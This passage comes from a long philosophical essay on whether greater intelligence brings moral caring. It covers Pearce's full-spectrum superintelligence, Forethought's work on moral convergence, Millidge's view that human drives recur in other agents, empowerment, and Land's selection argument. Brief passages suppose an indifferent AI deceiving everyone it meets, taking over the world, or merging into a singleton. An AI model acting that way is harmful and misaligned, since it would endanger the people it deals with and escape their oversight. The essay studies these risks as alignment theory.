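The AI researcher known as davidad has recently moved back towards the view that intelligence brings moral understanding. In *Dialogue*, he suggests that somewhere between the abilities of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a "natural abstraction" of goodness (roughly, a concept that many different minds would form because of how the world is organised). From 2016 to 2023 he had believed nearly the opposite, because the game-playing program AlphaZero seemed to show that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability.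 But language models learn from a vast amount of human moral writing. Even if they have the concept, they may have got it from that writing, so they don't show that a mind would discover it alone.

### Does knowing what is right move anyone to do it?

Suppose the visitor does discover that it ought to spare the locals. Philosophers disagree about whether this discovery must make it more inclined to spare them. *Internalists* about moral judgement think that judging an act to be wrong necessarily makes a person somewhat more averse to it. *Externalists* think that someone can sincerely judge that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal.

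*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that neither view guarantees good behaviour. Under externalism, an agent can believe that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity and still don't, and the visitor could likewise learn that killing is wrong and still kill.

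The motivation that internalism implies may be too weak to close the gap. Being "somewhat more averse" is compatible with a terminal weight on each local that is too small to save them. The visitor might also avoid learning the moral truth. The Forethought essay suggests that people who dislike lectures about charity may be protecting themselves from a belief that would cost them money. If an ore-loving visitor suspected that moral philosophy would make it care, it would have the same reason to avoid the subject as it had to refuse the pill that would do the same. But a mind that suspected nothing and came across the truth while thinking about something else would have no chance to refuse.

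Internalism protects the premise about motivation, but it also makes the premise about discovery harder to believe. If a moral judgement motivates by definition, then a visitor that remains unmoved hasn't made one. Like the paperclip maximiser that passes an ethics exam, it can still know which acts moral people call wrong, and this is enough to predict and deceive everyone it meets. A very capable mind could therefore get by without ever making a moral judgement.

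Realists may answer that failing to act on one's moral beliefs is irrational, like weakness of will, and that a superintelligence wouldn't do it. They can cite Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays as an example of irrationality, but Parfit specified that the man has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that the names of the days are only a convention, so more knowledge can't cure him.

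So a realist has to say that he lacks rationality in a richer sense, which includes responding properly to good reasons. Bostrom pointed out that a mind could lack this kind of rationality and still be superb at planning, and nobody has shown that powerful AIs will have it.

The argument works much better for an agent that already wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill contrast two versions of Alice, both of whom think that helping the poor is best. The first wants to help the poor and would carry on even if she learned that something else was better, while the second would switch. If there are moral truths and the second Alice can find them, her fairly vague wish to do right could grow into concern for every being. The visitor has no such wish, and Moorhouse and MacAskill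 doubt that most people have much of one.

### Pearce's argument from complete knowledge

Pearce thinks that favouring oneself is a mistake about the world, like believing that the sun goes round the earth. His argument doesn't depend on moral truths. *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Jane, who wants a burger, and a cow, which has a much stronger preference not to have its throat slit. Jane feels her own craving vividly and the cow's terror hardly at all, so she puts her craving first. But the terror is just as real, and Pearce thinks Jane has mistaken a limit on what she can feel for a fact about the world.

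In another of Pearce's examples, Jill owns slaves. She can't feel their desire for freedom, but she knows it is stronger than her desire for comfort, and she frees them. Pearce compares this with leaving a pension fund alone. Jill can't feel what she will want as an old woman either, but most people would call her irrational if she emptied the account and left herself destitute. If she should take account of her future wants without feeling them, it isn't obvious why she may ignore what the slaves want.

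Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, applies this to superintelligence. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Each of us seems to be at the centre of the world. Natural selection favoured this impression because it helped our ancestors' genes, but it is an illusion.
2. To understand the world completely, a mind must understand experiences as well as physical facts, so it must know what it is like to be each creature.
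3. Knowing what agony is like means having something like it, and being disturbing is part of what agony is.
4. A mind with complete understanding would therefore feel everyone's pain as its own, and would no more hurt others needlessly than it would hurt itself.

He draws on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who watch someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He imagines a far more powerful version that covers every kind of feeling in every creature, and calls a mind with it a "full-spectrum superintelligence".

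Pearce can also explain sadists as people who misunderstand what their victims feel. A bully enjoys watching a victim panic, but the victim doesn't enjoy panicking, so the bully has an inaccurate picture of panic. Pearce notes that electrically stimulating a particular part of the brain makes everything seem funny. A father in that state might laugh while his child drowned, but we would learn nothing about drowning from his laughter.

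Realists struggle to explain why a moral fact would move a mind that didn't already care. Pearce's argument handles this better because it appeals to a feeling that bothers whoever has it. He thinks a cow counts for more than a mosquito because its preferences are stronger, so his ideal agent's caring is universal but very unevenly distributed.

### An agent that understands pain and is unmoved

The visitor can already predict everything a local in agony will do and say, and it carries on mining.

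Yudkowsky argued in reply to Pearce that this visitor isn't missing any knowledge. Knowing something about the world means being able to rule out ways the world might have been, and the visitor has ruled out all but one. If understanding a motive required sharing it, Pearce himself couldn't understand a creature that felt about paperclips as we feel about happiness, because he would then be making paperclips.

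Pearce doubts that such a creature is possible. He says that things can seem valuable to animals only if they are connected to the brain's pleasure and pain systems. If a surgeon cut that connection in a man obsessed with paperclips, he would lose interest in them, whereas agony is bad in itself for whoever feels it. This may be true of animals, but Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser doesn't find paperclips rewarding, and it doesn't need to feel anything about them to make them.

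Even if Pearce is right that the visitor can't understand the local through prediction alone and must run a copy of the local's pain that really hurts, that copy could sit in a part of the visitor that has no influence on its plans. One participant in the exchange with Pearce compared this to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which doesn't swerve to avoid someone's head. Our own pain takes over our behaviour because our brains evolved to work that way. Whether a feeling guides an agent's actions depends on how the agent is built, and learning more about the feeling needn't change that.

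Psychopaths are the nearest human case. Pearce accepts that they can know their victims suffer, and can predict other people better than those people can predict themselves. He thinks they still lack a richer kind of understanding, and that a psychopath who felt others' pain as his own couldn't go on hurting them. That seems plausible, but such a psychopath would have gained a new connection between other people's pain and his own motives, and it's misleading to call that just another piece of knowledge. G Gordon Worley III makes a related objection in a comment on the excerpt, that Pearce's argument works only for minds that model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves. Soares thinks this shared machinery makes human empathy possible.

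Even a visitor with this connection might not do what the locals want. It would want the pain to stop, and it could end it by killing them all painlessly in their sleep. Pearce allows that his superintelligence might rebuild a person into a "blissful smart angel", though he thinks it could never wantonly hurt anyone.

The claim about illusion also has a problem. The visitor can know that it is one creature among billions and still want ore, because wanting ore isn't a belief and so can't be false. The pension example does challenge people who care about all of their own future, since they have to explain why their concern stops at themselves. But the visitor can reply that it doesn't care about its own future feelings either.

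### An agent with no experience

Pearce concedes that his argument does not apply to a machine that feels nothing. Such a machine "can't know or care", he writes, and somebody could program it to fill the universe with bliss or misery without it having any idea what it was doing. *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence* classes digital computers as machines of this kind, including the large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT. On his own account, therefore, the argument gives no reason to expect kindness from the kind of AI that companies are building. He has also said that if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is feasible, the orthogonality thesis is most likely true.

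Other people think a digital computer could have experiences. If they're right, the argument might apply to some AIs, though those AIs would still need the right connection between the pain they represent and the plans they make.

Pearce's remaining defence is that a machine that doesn't understand agony is ignorant of a basic feature of the world, and so isn't really superintelligent. This is a point about what should be called superintelligent. A defender of his view, replying to Worley, agrees that an unfeeling AI could still take over the world, but says it couldn't explore unfamiliar kinds of experience. That limitation wouldn't protect the locals much, because to kill them the visitor only needs to plan and fight better than they do.

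The remaining claim is about minds that have feelings, represent other people's feelings with the same machinery as their own, and act on these feelings. Humans fit this description fairly well, and they have been learning about one another for thousands of years.

### The expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer describes human moral history as an *expanding circle*. People's concern once stopped at their family or tribe, then spread to their nation, other races and, to some extent, animals. Singer attributes much of this expansion to reason. If I want to justify my conduct to other people, I have to offer reasons that don't depend on who I am, and such reasons usually cover outsiders as well.

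There is plenty of evidence that caring has expanded. In the last few centuries, many societies abolished slavery, extended civil rights and gave women the vote. In the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries, values tend to shift from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. Understanding probably helped in some cases. A person who vividly imagines life as a slave is less likely to support slavery, and that could be true even if there are no moral truths.

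But the circle has also shrunk in some ways. Factory farming hadn't begun in 1900, and by 2025, as the Forethought essay notes, it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. People now slaughter some 200 million chickens every day. The ancient Egyptians, who fed and clothed their gods, might also think us cruel for neglecting ours. That example is weaker, because most people who stopped feeding the gods did so because they stopped believing in them, and universal caring doesn't require anyone to care about beings that don't exist.

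Chickens are a good test of why moral concern spreads. If people came to care because they understood more, chickens should have benefited as biologists learned more about animals' pain and fear. If concern spread mainly because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and won allies, chickens should have gained very little, since they can't do any of that. Their treatment has become much worse over a century in which scientific knowledge grew enormously. Some people did become vegetarians or campaign for animals, so understanding can have an effect without bargaining power, but the effect has been far too small to outweigh the demand for cheap meat.

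Reciprocity is one of several rival explanations that fit the more hopeful parts of the record. Trade makes strangers useful and police make murder risky, so decent people do well. A visitor that faces no police and needs no trading partners has neither of these reasons to be decent.

Another is wealth, which reduces how much an agent gives up by being kind. In the ore example, killing the locals gained the visitor ten tonnes, so it spared them only if it gave each of them a weight above 0.01. If better mining equipment cut the gain to one tonne, any weight above 0.001 would be enough. A visitor with a weight of 0.005 would then spare the locals instead of killing them, without having become any kinder. Some of the apparent moral progress in rich countries may have happened this way. Pearce hopes that meat grown without animals will make even weak concern enough for people to spare farm animals.

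Culture and power could also explain much of the spread of liberal values. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against polygamy after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many countries gave up the slave trade because Britain pressed them to. Forethought suggests that the rise of liberal values may be a single historical trend that could have gone differently. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, the world might have converged on authoritarian values, and people might now describe that as moral progress. Or liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case the trend could end once human labour loses its economic value.

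We also judge the past by values we got from the history we are judging, so it is not surprising that moral opinion has moved towards modern opinion.

Aaronson thinks education can improve people morally. He answers the obvious counterexample of educated Nazis by saying that the professors who supported Hitler were mostly second-rate and resented better colleagues, and he names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. But a list of famous names is a poor way to measure a correlation, and Jordan, a founder of quantum mechanics, is enough to show that great intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for everyone. Education might still improve people morally on average.

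### Eight billion people are not eight billion tests

Suppose, despite all this, that understanding really was the main cause of the expansion. This would still tell us little about minds in general. Compare two hypotheses. $H_1$ is that any mind that learns enough about others comes to care about them. $H_2$ is that this happens only in creatures with something like a mammal's capacity for empathy. If both give an 80% chance to the expansion $E$ that we see in human history, then

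$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{0.8}{0.8}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

and the evidence leaves the odds between them exactly where they were. It does count against a third hypothesis, that knowledge never affects what anyone cares about.

More human examples add little evidence. Humans all descend from the same ancestors, have similarly structured brains and spend years as children depending on someone's affection. In recent centuries, they have even read many of the same books. Similar moral views in Sweden and Uruguay are therefore not fully independent evidence. A species of intelligent octopus that had gone from solitary hunting to universal caring by its own efforts would be far better evidence, but no such species is known.

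Differences among humans are more useful, because we can compare people who differ in one respect but are otherwise roughly alike. A clever psychopath may have the same education as his neighbours and know as much about suffering, but their pain affects him differently. This favours $H_2$ a little.

### Would people agree after enough reflection?

Perhaps history is a poor guide because humans have done so little moral thinking. A person with superintelligent advisers might get the benefit of millions of years of reflection and correct every factual mistake. MacAskill reports in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that a surprising number of people, including some who don't believe in moral truths, think this would give even a world dictator quite a good chance of producing a near-best future.

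*Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence) is unlikely. In WAM-convergence, most people with power would arrive at an accurate view of what is good and be strongly motivated to pursue it.

Today's agreement is weak evidence that people's values will converge, because people mostly agree about things like health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both pay for hospitals. If technology let them pursue their ultimate goals directly, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires in it, which the second might find worthless. The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever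 way they go, but over a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will take them far apart.

People may also refuse to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after centuries of careful thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. You would probably buy the present anyway.

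Abundance offers a better reason for hope. Someone who has everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on others, even if they care about others very little. Let a person with wealth $W$ keep $s$ and give away the rest, and suppose that each further unit they keep is worth less to them than the last:

$$U=\ln s+k(W-s)$$

Here $k$ is how much they value each unit that goes to others. Setting the derivative $1/s-k$ to zero gives $s=1/k$. If $k$ is 0.001, they keep the first 1,000 units and give away the rest, so with a million units they give away 99.9%.

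The result depends heavily on the logarithm. If they value each extra unit for themselves as much as the last, so that $U=s+k(W-s)$, then with the same $k$ they never give anything away, however rich they become. The essay's examples of such desires include wanting to own more and more galaxies, or to live for twice as many blissful years. Present billionaires also give away little of what they could. Their total wealth is around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield.

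The essay's central argument against WAM-convergence is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct view will probably seem strange, even alien, to most people, so they may not want to learn it or act on it. If realism is false, there is no moral fact for people to converge on, and they will settle open questions in different ways. Two people could both become utilitarians who want to maximise happiness and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

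MacAskill previously thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through the arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, mainly because groups with different values might trade with each other. These figures are expected shares of the possible value, not probabilities that people will agree.

The estimates also don't cover universal caring, which is much easier to reach. The two utilitarians who disagree about happiness both care about everyone. The argument from open questions therefore shows that reflective people may want different futures, but not that any of them would leave someone out. The points about motivation also apply to universal caring, because someone who ignores their own moral conclusions, or only ever wanted more galaxies, may never come to care about strangers.

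Moorhouse and MacAskill think that either almost no convergence or broad convergence among humans, aliens and AIs is more plausible than the common view that humans would converge with each other after reflection but aliens and AIs wouldn't converge with them. Human nature doesn't constrain values tightly enough to lead billions of people to one very precise set. If they all reached it anyway, something about the world must have led them there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and it would probably lead aliens and AIs there too.

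This reasoning depends on the target being narrow. If the target were only that people give every being some weight, shared human empathy and long reflection might be enough to reach it, but neither would lead an AI without that empathy to do the same.

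## The case that parts of human values would recur in other agents

An AI that lacked human empathy could still resemble us in other ways. Curious people learn useful things, and people with friends get help when they fall ill. An AI would also have to learn about the world, and it may develop among others of its kind, so it could have its own versions of curiosity and friendship even if its values as a whole were nothing like ours.

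Beren Millidge set out this view in a keynote talk in San Diego in December 2025 (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). He complained that people in AI safety treat human values as arbitrary, like a string of bits that somebody has to specify. He thinks human drives arose, fairly obviously, as solutions to problems that our ancestors faced and that many other agents will face too.

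### Does competition destroy values or create them?

Millidge was partly answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who worries about a world of many AIs that can copy themselves quickly. These AIs might compete so hard that any that used some of their resources to be kind would lose to those that put everything into growth, and eventually only the second kind would be left.

Millidge replies that our ancestors went through fierce competition of this kind and humans still ended up with values, so something must be wrong with the claim that competition removes them. He also points out that no single best plankton has taken over, even though plankton compete in water that is much the same everywhere. When one species spreads, whatever is good at countering it does better, which reduces the spreading species' advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

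The human example shows that fierce competition can leave an agent with values. The plankton example is weaker support for his case, because he admits that plankton presumably have no values, and because it shows variety rather than convergence. If competition keeps producing new ways to survive, it may also produce new sets of drives. One commenter on the talk thinks evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

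Another commenter objected that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He claimed only that competition can produce things we would call good, as it did in humans, and that whether it does depends heavily on the circumstances.

### The components one by one

An animal that only repeated what had worked before would never find anything better. Curiosity makes animals try things before they have evidence that those things will help, and play similarly makes them practise skills before they need them. Young animals of many species play-fight long before they have to fight in earnest. Rats still play after surgeons have removed the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of the learning and planning, so they can't be playing because they have worked out that practice will be useful.

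Octopuses are better evidence than other mammals that curiosity can evolve independently, because mammals may all have inherited theirs from a common ancestor. Octopuses also investigate unfamiliar objects, and their last common ancestor with us was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived over 500 million years ago.

Human curiosity also has parts that solving the problem doesn't require. Yudkowsky and Soares separate several of them in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the site of *If Anyone Builds It*. People have an impulse to investigate, but they also enjoy finding things out, approve of that enjoyment, and may feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish. Our curiosity also doesn't fit modern conditions very well. People were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts, while the equations, which have far more practical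 value, often bore students today.

Boredom helps with the related problem of when to stop using what one has and look for something better. According to *Boredom*, a chapter in *Boredom Is in Your Mind*, all animals must balance the two, and boredom may be the signal to switch. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that looking for information is so important to learning that it may have come to be valued for its own sake, while activities that teach us nothing may have become unpleasant. But an animal could switch at the right time without feeling anything like our boredom. Yudkowsky writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that evolved aliens might or might not share it.

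Affection gives an animal companions who will help it when it is in trouble. Millidge thinks anyone who has kept a pet can see that other animals feel something like affection. He adds that cooperation has evolved independently many times. This is stronger evidence than affection in any number of mammals, but it is evidence only about cooperation, which can exist without affection, as it does among the cells in a liver.

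A commenter on the talk describes affection as a spectrum. At one end, an animal merely associates a companion with something good, such as food. At the other, it seeks the companion out, grooms it, responds instinctively to its signals and tries to further its interests, usually within limits set by its culture. Only an animal near the second end gives its companion any terminal weight. Another commenter models human affection as a coefficient, much like the visitor's $w$, that measures how far one person has taken on another's goals.

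Anger deters cheats, and Millidge also defends envy, because it makes people resist anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. The evidence from other animals is weaker here. Many animals threaten a rival that takes their food, but they may just be defending the food. People also get angry at fictional characters and broken machines, which suggests that human anger is a drive rather than a calculation about who will cheat next. If parts of human values do recur in AIs, they may include some we don't want, such as anger and envy.

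Millidge thinks cultures build abstract norms such as justice on top of these drives. Nobody is born knowing these norms, so each generation has to teach them to the next, and in the process makes them more systematic, eventually arriving at ideas as abstract as utilitarianism. Honesty lets people rely on promises, and liberalism lets people who disagree about religion trade instead of fighting. Millidge says liberal societies out-competed most others in the 18th and 19th centuries, and he thinks a society of AIs might invent something similar. As far as anyone knows, no other animal has such norms, and human societies are not independent tests of whether other agents would develop them.

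| Component | Problem it helps with | Evidence from other animals | What looks specifically human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and play | Learning things before their use is clear | Good, and not only in mammals | Treating knowledge as a worthy end; preferring a good story to useful equations |
| Boredom | Knowing when to try something else | Good for the switching, less clear for the feeling | Wanting variety even after finding the best option |
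| Affection and friendship | Having allies in times of trouble | Good in social mammals | Who counts as a friend, and how far loyalty goes |
| Anger and envy | Deterring cheats and limiting anyone's power | Mixed | Anger at fictional villains and broken machines |
| Honesty and liberalism | Letting large groups trust each other | None | The concepts, and the teaching that passes them on |

### When cooperation produces values

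Millidge doesn't expect values like these to appear everywhere. He gives six conditions for them, and has doubts about whether AIs would meet several:

- *Roughly equal power*: a group can then restrain any one member. An AI far ahead of the rest would have less reason to cooperate, and a singleton would have none.
- *Positive-sum dealings*: both sides must be able to gain. Humans want many different things at different times, so they can usually find something to trade. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers would find it harder.
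- *A need to prevent defection*: many human values exist to stop people from cheating. If AIs could read each other's minds, cheating might become impossible and those values would have nothing left to do.
- *Memory and reputation*: an agent has more reason to behave well if it will meet the same partners again and they will remember what it did.
- *Communication*: diplomacy and large-scale cooperation are very difficult without it.
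- *Limited computation*: people follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every consequence of every theft. An AI that could work out exactly when betrayal would pay might not need the rule.

His worry about power applies mainly to extreme cases. He points out that the other agents can still form a coalition against the most powerful agent until it is more powerful than all of them combined. The example of the paperclip and stapler AIs is weaker than it looks, because both could gain by not fighting. They might even merge. A commenter imagines a paperclip mind absorbing a stapler mind that has 1% of the bargaining power, producing a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staplers.

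AIs may well meet the conditions on memory and communication better than humans do. Millidge thinks they could exchange mental states directly and remember a betrayal from 60 years ago. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer more land had to appoint a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Minds that cooperated this closely might combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals.

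But better cooperation doesn't necessarily mean more human-like values. The abilities that would make AIs better partners than humans, such as reading each other's thoughts, could also remove the reasons they would develop values like honesty.

Millidge hopes that a very large combined mind would have fairly decent values, because other minds would have to find those values acceptable before agreeing to join. In the commenter's merger, however, the stapler mind contributes to the combined values because it has something to bargain with, and a mind with no bargaining power might contribute nothing. Millidge also thinks minds may keep combining until only a singleton is left, and nobody could then undo it. So even if the conditions hold at first, they may not last.

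### Can one drive explain several components?

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, called *empowerment*. Cannell (2022) argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that curiosity, fun and the pursuit of status can all come from a drive to increase empowerment. An agent with more options can better pursue almost any goal, so natural selection would tend to favour animals that seek options.

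One common version of the measure is

$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's next few actions and $S$ is the state of the world afterwards. $I$ is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits we learn about $S$ from knowing $A$. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a predictable result, the maximum is $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of states the agent can reach.

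Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the middle of a room it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits, and in a locked cupboard only one, which gives zero. Cannell reports that simple artificial agents with a drive for empowerment move to the middle of rooms, use keys and escape from predators.

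He derives the other drives by asking what would increase an agent's control. A newborn has to explore to learn what its actions do, which gives it a reason to be curious. Much of what an adult can achieve depends on other people, so status helps. On his account, video games are fun because they give players an exaggerated sense of gaining control.

These parts of human values can conflict. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) describes a proof by David Abel that no agent can maximise both its empowerment (roughly, how much control it has) and its plasticity (roughly, how much its experience can influence what it does).

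Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), agrees that someone deliberately seeking empowerment would do many of the things people do, such as making friends and saving money. He doubts that a drive for empowerment motivates people, since babies can't work out which actions will give them more options later. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes thinks evolution gave us many specific drives that together approximate a wish for empowerment. For example, a vengeful person may benefit from a fearsome reputation without having planned to.

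Cannell answers that a general learning signal makes babies try to control whatever affects them, first their limbs and later their parents' moods, so they don't need to work anything out. He thinks bats and humans behave differently mostly because they have different arms.

If Cannell is right, agents very unlike us could acquire several human-like drives from a single simple source, whereas on Byrnes's view each drive needed its own history. Byrnes guessed that a full description of innate human drives would take thousands of lines of code, and even Cannell accepted this as reasonable. That leaves plenty of room for other agents' drives to differ from ours.

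The proposal also leaves out the components that matter most for universal caring. Cannell treats sexual attraction, empathy, love and altruism as exceptions, because evolution needed them for reproduction and for keeping families and allies together. Wanting more options wouldn't reliably protect the locals either. The visitor might hesitate to kill them because it couldn't bring them back, but letting them keep the land would also rule out everything the visitor could do with it.

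An agent could seek empowerment for somebody else. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an artificial assistant opened a door for another agent without knowing what that agent wanted. When the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel because that agent would have had fewer options there. Cannell hopes to build altruistic AIs on this principle. But in the experiment the researchers chose whose options the assistant would increase, and the principle of empowerment didn't determine their choice.

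### Doing the same work by calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares think proponents of the middle view confuse a task with one way of doing it. Every capable agent has to gather information, but it can do so without enjoying it, by estimating how much the information would be worth.

Suppose the visitor has time to mine one of two places. A known site will yield 10 tonnes of ore. An odd-looking patch of ground has a 5% chance of yielding 60 tonnes and otherwise yields nothing, so it yields 3 tonnes on average. If the visitor has to choose now, it mines the known site. If it could first dig a test pit to find out what is under the patch, it would get 60 tonnes 5% of the time and 10 tonnes otherwise, which is 12.5 on average. The information is worth 2.5 tonnes, so if digging the pit takes effort equivalent to one tonne, the visitor digs.

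In general, the value of information is

$$\text{VOI}=\sum_x P(x)\max_a EU(a\mid x)-\max_a EU(a)$$

where $x$ ranges over the possible answers and $a$ over the actions available. If the patch has a probability $p$ of holding ore, this comes to $60p+10(1-p)-10=50p$ tonnes. A visitor that cares only about ore therefore digs wherever $p$ is above 2%.

Another visitor is curious, and values each thing it finds out as much as a tonne of ore. It digs wherever there is any chance of ore, since $50p+1$ is greater than 1. Both visitors dig on the 5% patch. On a patch with a 1% chance, only the curious one digs, and it loses half a tonne of ore on average.

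Defenders of curiosity may answer that the most useful discoveries are those nobody could have predicted. Perhaps the visitor thinks dull patches have a 1% chance of ore, but more than a quarter of them actually have a 5% chance. The average is then above 2%, and the curious visitor does better. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a calculating mind could notice this kind of mistake from past cases and correct for it. It could investigate strange noises every time and discoloured ground whenever that took little effort. A few test pits in dull ground would be worth digging to check its estimates.

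They treat boredom in the same way. A superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake, and can only identify it by tasting, might use up a whole galaxy over a million years without trying exactly the same cheesecake twice. Once further improvements became tiny, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best kind and eat that until the end of time. It would explore as much as it needed to without ever getting bored.

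Such a mind wouldn't want to acquire our feelings either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare offering it those feelings to offering you a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. You open car doors to go somewhere, and the drug wouldn't help you get there. It might even distract you from going. Similarly, promising the mind that curiosity would make it happy wouldn't give it a reason to become curious unless it already wanted to be happy. It wouldn't need happiness to succeed, just as the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without feeling anything.

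A commenter on Millidge's talk makes the same argument about friendship. If AIs cooperated only while it benefited them, like the visitor with $w=0$, their society could have plenty of cooperation but no friendship.

### When a rule of thumb becomes a value

Millidge thinks many human values are rules of thumb about when to cooperate. Real agents rely on rules of thumb because they can't calculate everything. He agrees that an agent with enough computing power wouldn't need values of this kind.

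The same commenter points out that an agent can rely on a rule without valuing it. As a child he learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped when it was no longer useful. He used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when somebody suggested a better one. People follow thousands of such rules and can easily drop them without being superintelligent. If an AI's rule against betrayal was like this, the AI might follow it only until it thought of an exception.

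Human drives are harder to drop because evolution built them in. It favoured ancestors who did useful things, and many of them came to want those things for their own sake. As Yudkowsky notes in *In Praise of Boredom*, sex is fun even for people who use birth control. People can't switch off such a drive just by learning what it evolved for.

Training could have a similar effect on an AI. If it rewards a network for investigating things, the network might end up wanting to investigate them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may acquire some terminal values this way. In one of their examples, an AI comes to care about writing code that uses memory elegantly because doing so once helped it with some other goal. They expect the details of such drives to differ from ours, because training would produce its own way of getting an AI to investigate things.

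Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a simple curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But an agent judges such a change by the values it has now. The curious visitor could save about 50 tonnes over 100 patches, each with a 1% chance of ore, by giving up its curiosity. But it would lose 100 discoveries that it values at a tonne each, so it would keep the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote that limits the claim to AIs that don't already prefer to do the work in an emotional way.

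So whether training produces a terminal drive or only a habit matters a lot. A visitor with only a habit of investigating would stop investigating on dull ground, while one that valued discoveries would carry on and accept the loss. The curious visitor might still lose out to a rival with 50 more tonnes of ore. Another commenter thinks human decency has the same weakness, because people often cooperate even when they could gain by cheating. That works well among humans, but selfish AIs that copy themselves quickly could exploit them.

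### Which components have the best case?

Curiosity would recur in other agents, if we define it loosely. Almost any capable agent will gather information. Many agents shaped by evolution or training that can't calculate everything may also want to explore for its own sake. But we have little reason to expect them to enjoy the same discoveries as humans, or to admire a raccoon for trying to open a container.

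Even a drive that resembles human curiosity can produce very different behaviour. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI driven to get better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered that it could satisfy this drive far better by building devices that encrypted long strings of zeros and later revealed the key. The data would look random until the key appeared, then compress to almost nothing. Such an AI would explore just enough to learn how to build the devices.

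There is a good case that boredom would recur in other agents if it means switching to something new when there is more to gain, but a poor one if it means disliking repetition even after the search is over. Punishing cheats should also be common wherever cheating is possible, although an agent could do it without anger. A policy of honesty makes sense for any agent that needs others to trust it. The case for liberalism is weaker, since it relies on the example of one species and on groups that would rather trade than fight.

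It is harder to judge whether affection would recur. Agents that live among equals and need each other's help will probably cooperate. If evolution or training builds in that tendency, some may come to care about their partners for their own sake. But an agent can have allies and a good reputation without caring about anyone. One commenter gives the example of corporations, which make and keep agreements, and says that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

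If the visitor shares only our curiosity, the locals are no longer safe, because it has already learned everything about them. Affection would protect them for longer, but the visitor would have developed it among creatures about as powerful as itself, so its affection might not extend to the much weaker locals.

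## The case that selection favours intelligence and growth instead

Competition may have given humans their affection for one another, but it could push more powerful agents towards something less friendly. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks that as minds become more capable, they converge on wanting intelligence itself. If he is right, the visitor won't stay interested in ore. It will come to want more knowledge, more options and more power to think, or a rival that wants those things will replace it, and either one will still have a use for the land under the villages.

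*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous lumpenspace, develops Land's view into an argument about which agents survive.

### How ore could give way to intelligence

Almost any agent has a reason to stay alive, gather resources and become cleverer, because these help with nearly every goal. Omohundro and Bostrom treat them as instrumental values, but Land thinks terminal values eventually turn into them. In lumpenspace's version of the argument, nature has only ever produced terminal values by exaggerating instrumental ones, as when animals that needed food came to want it. Unlike a claw, which helps an animal in one niche, intelligence helps in every niche and improves every other means, so selection should finally settle on it as a terminal value.

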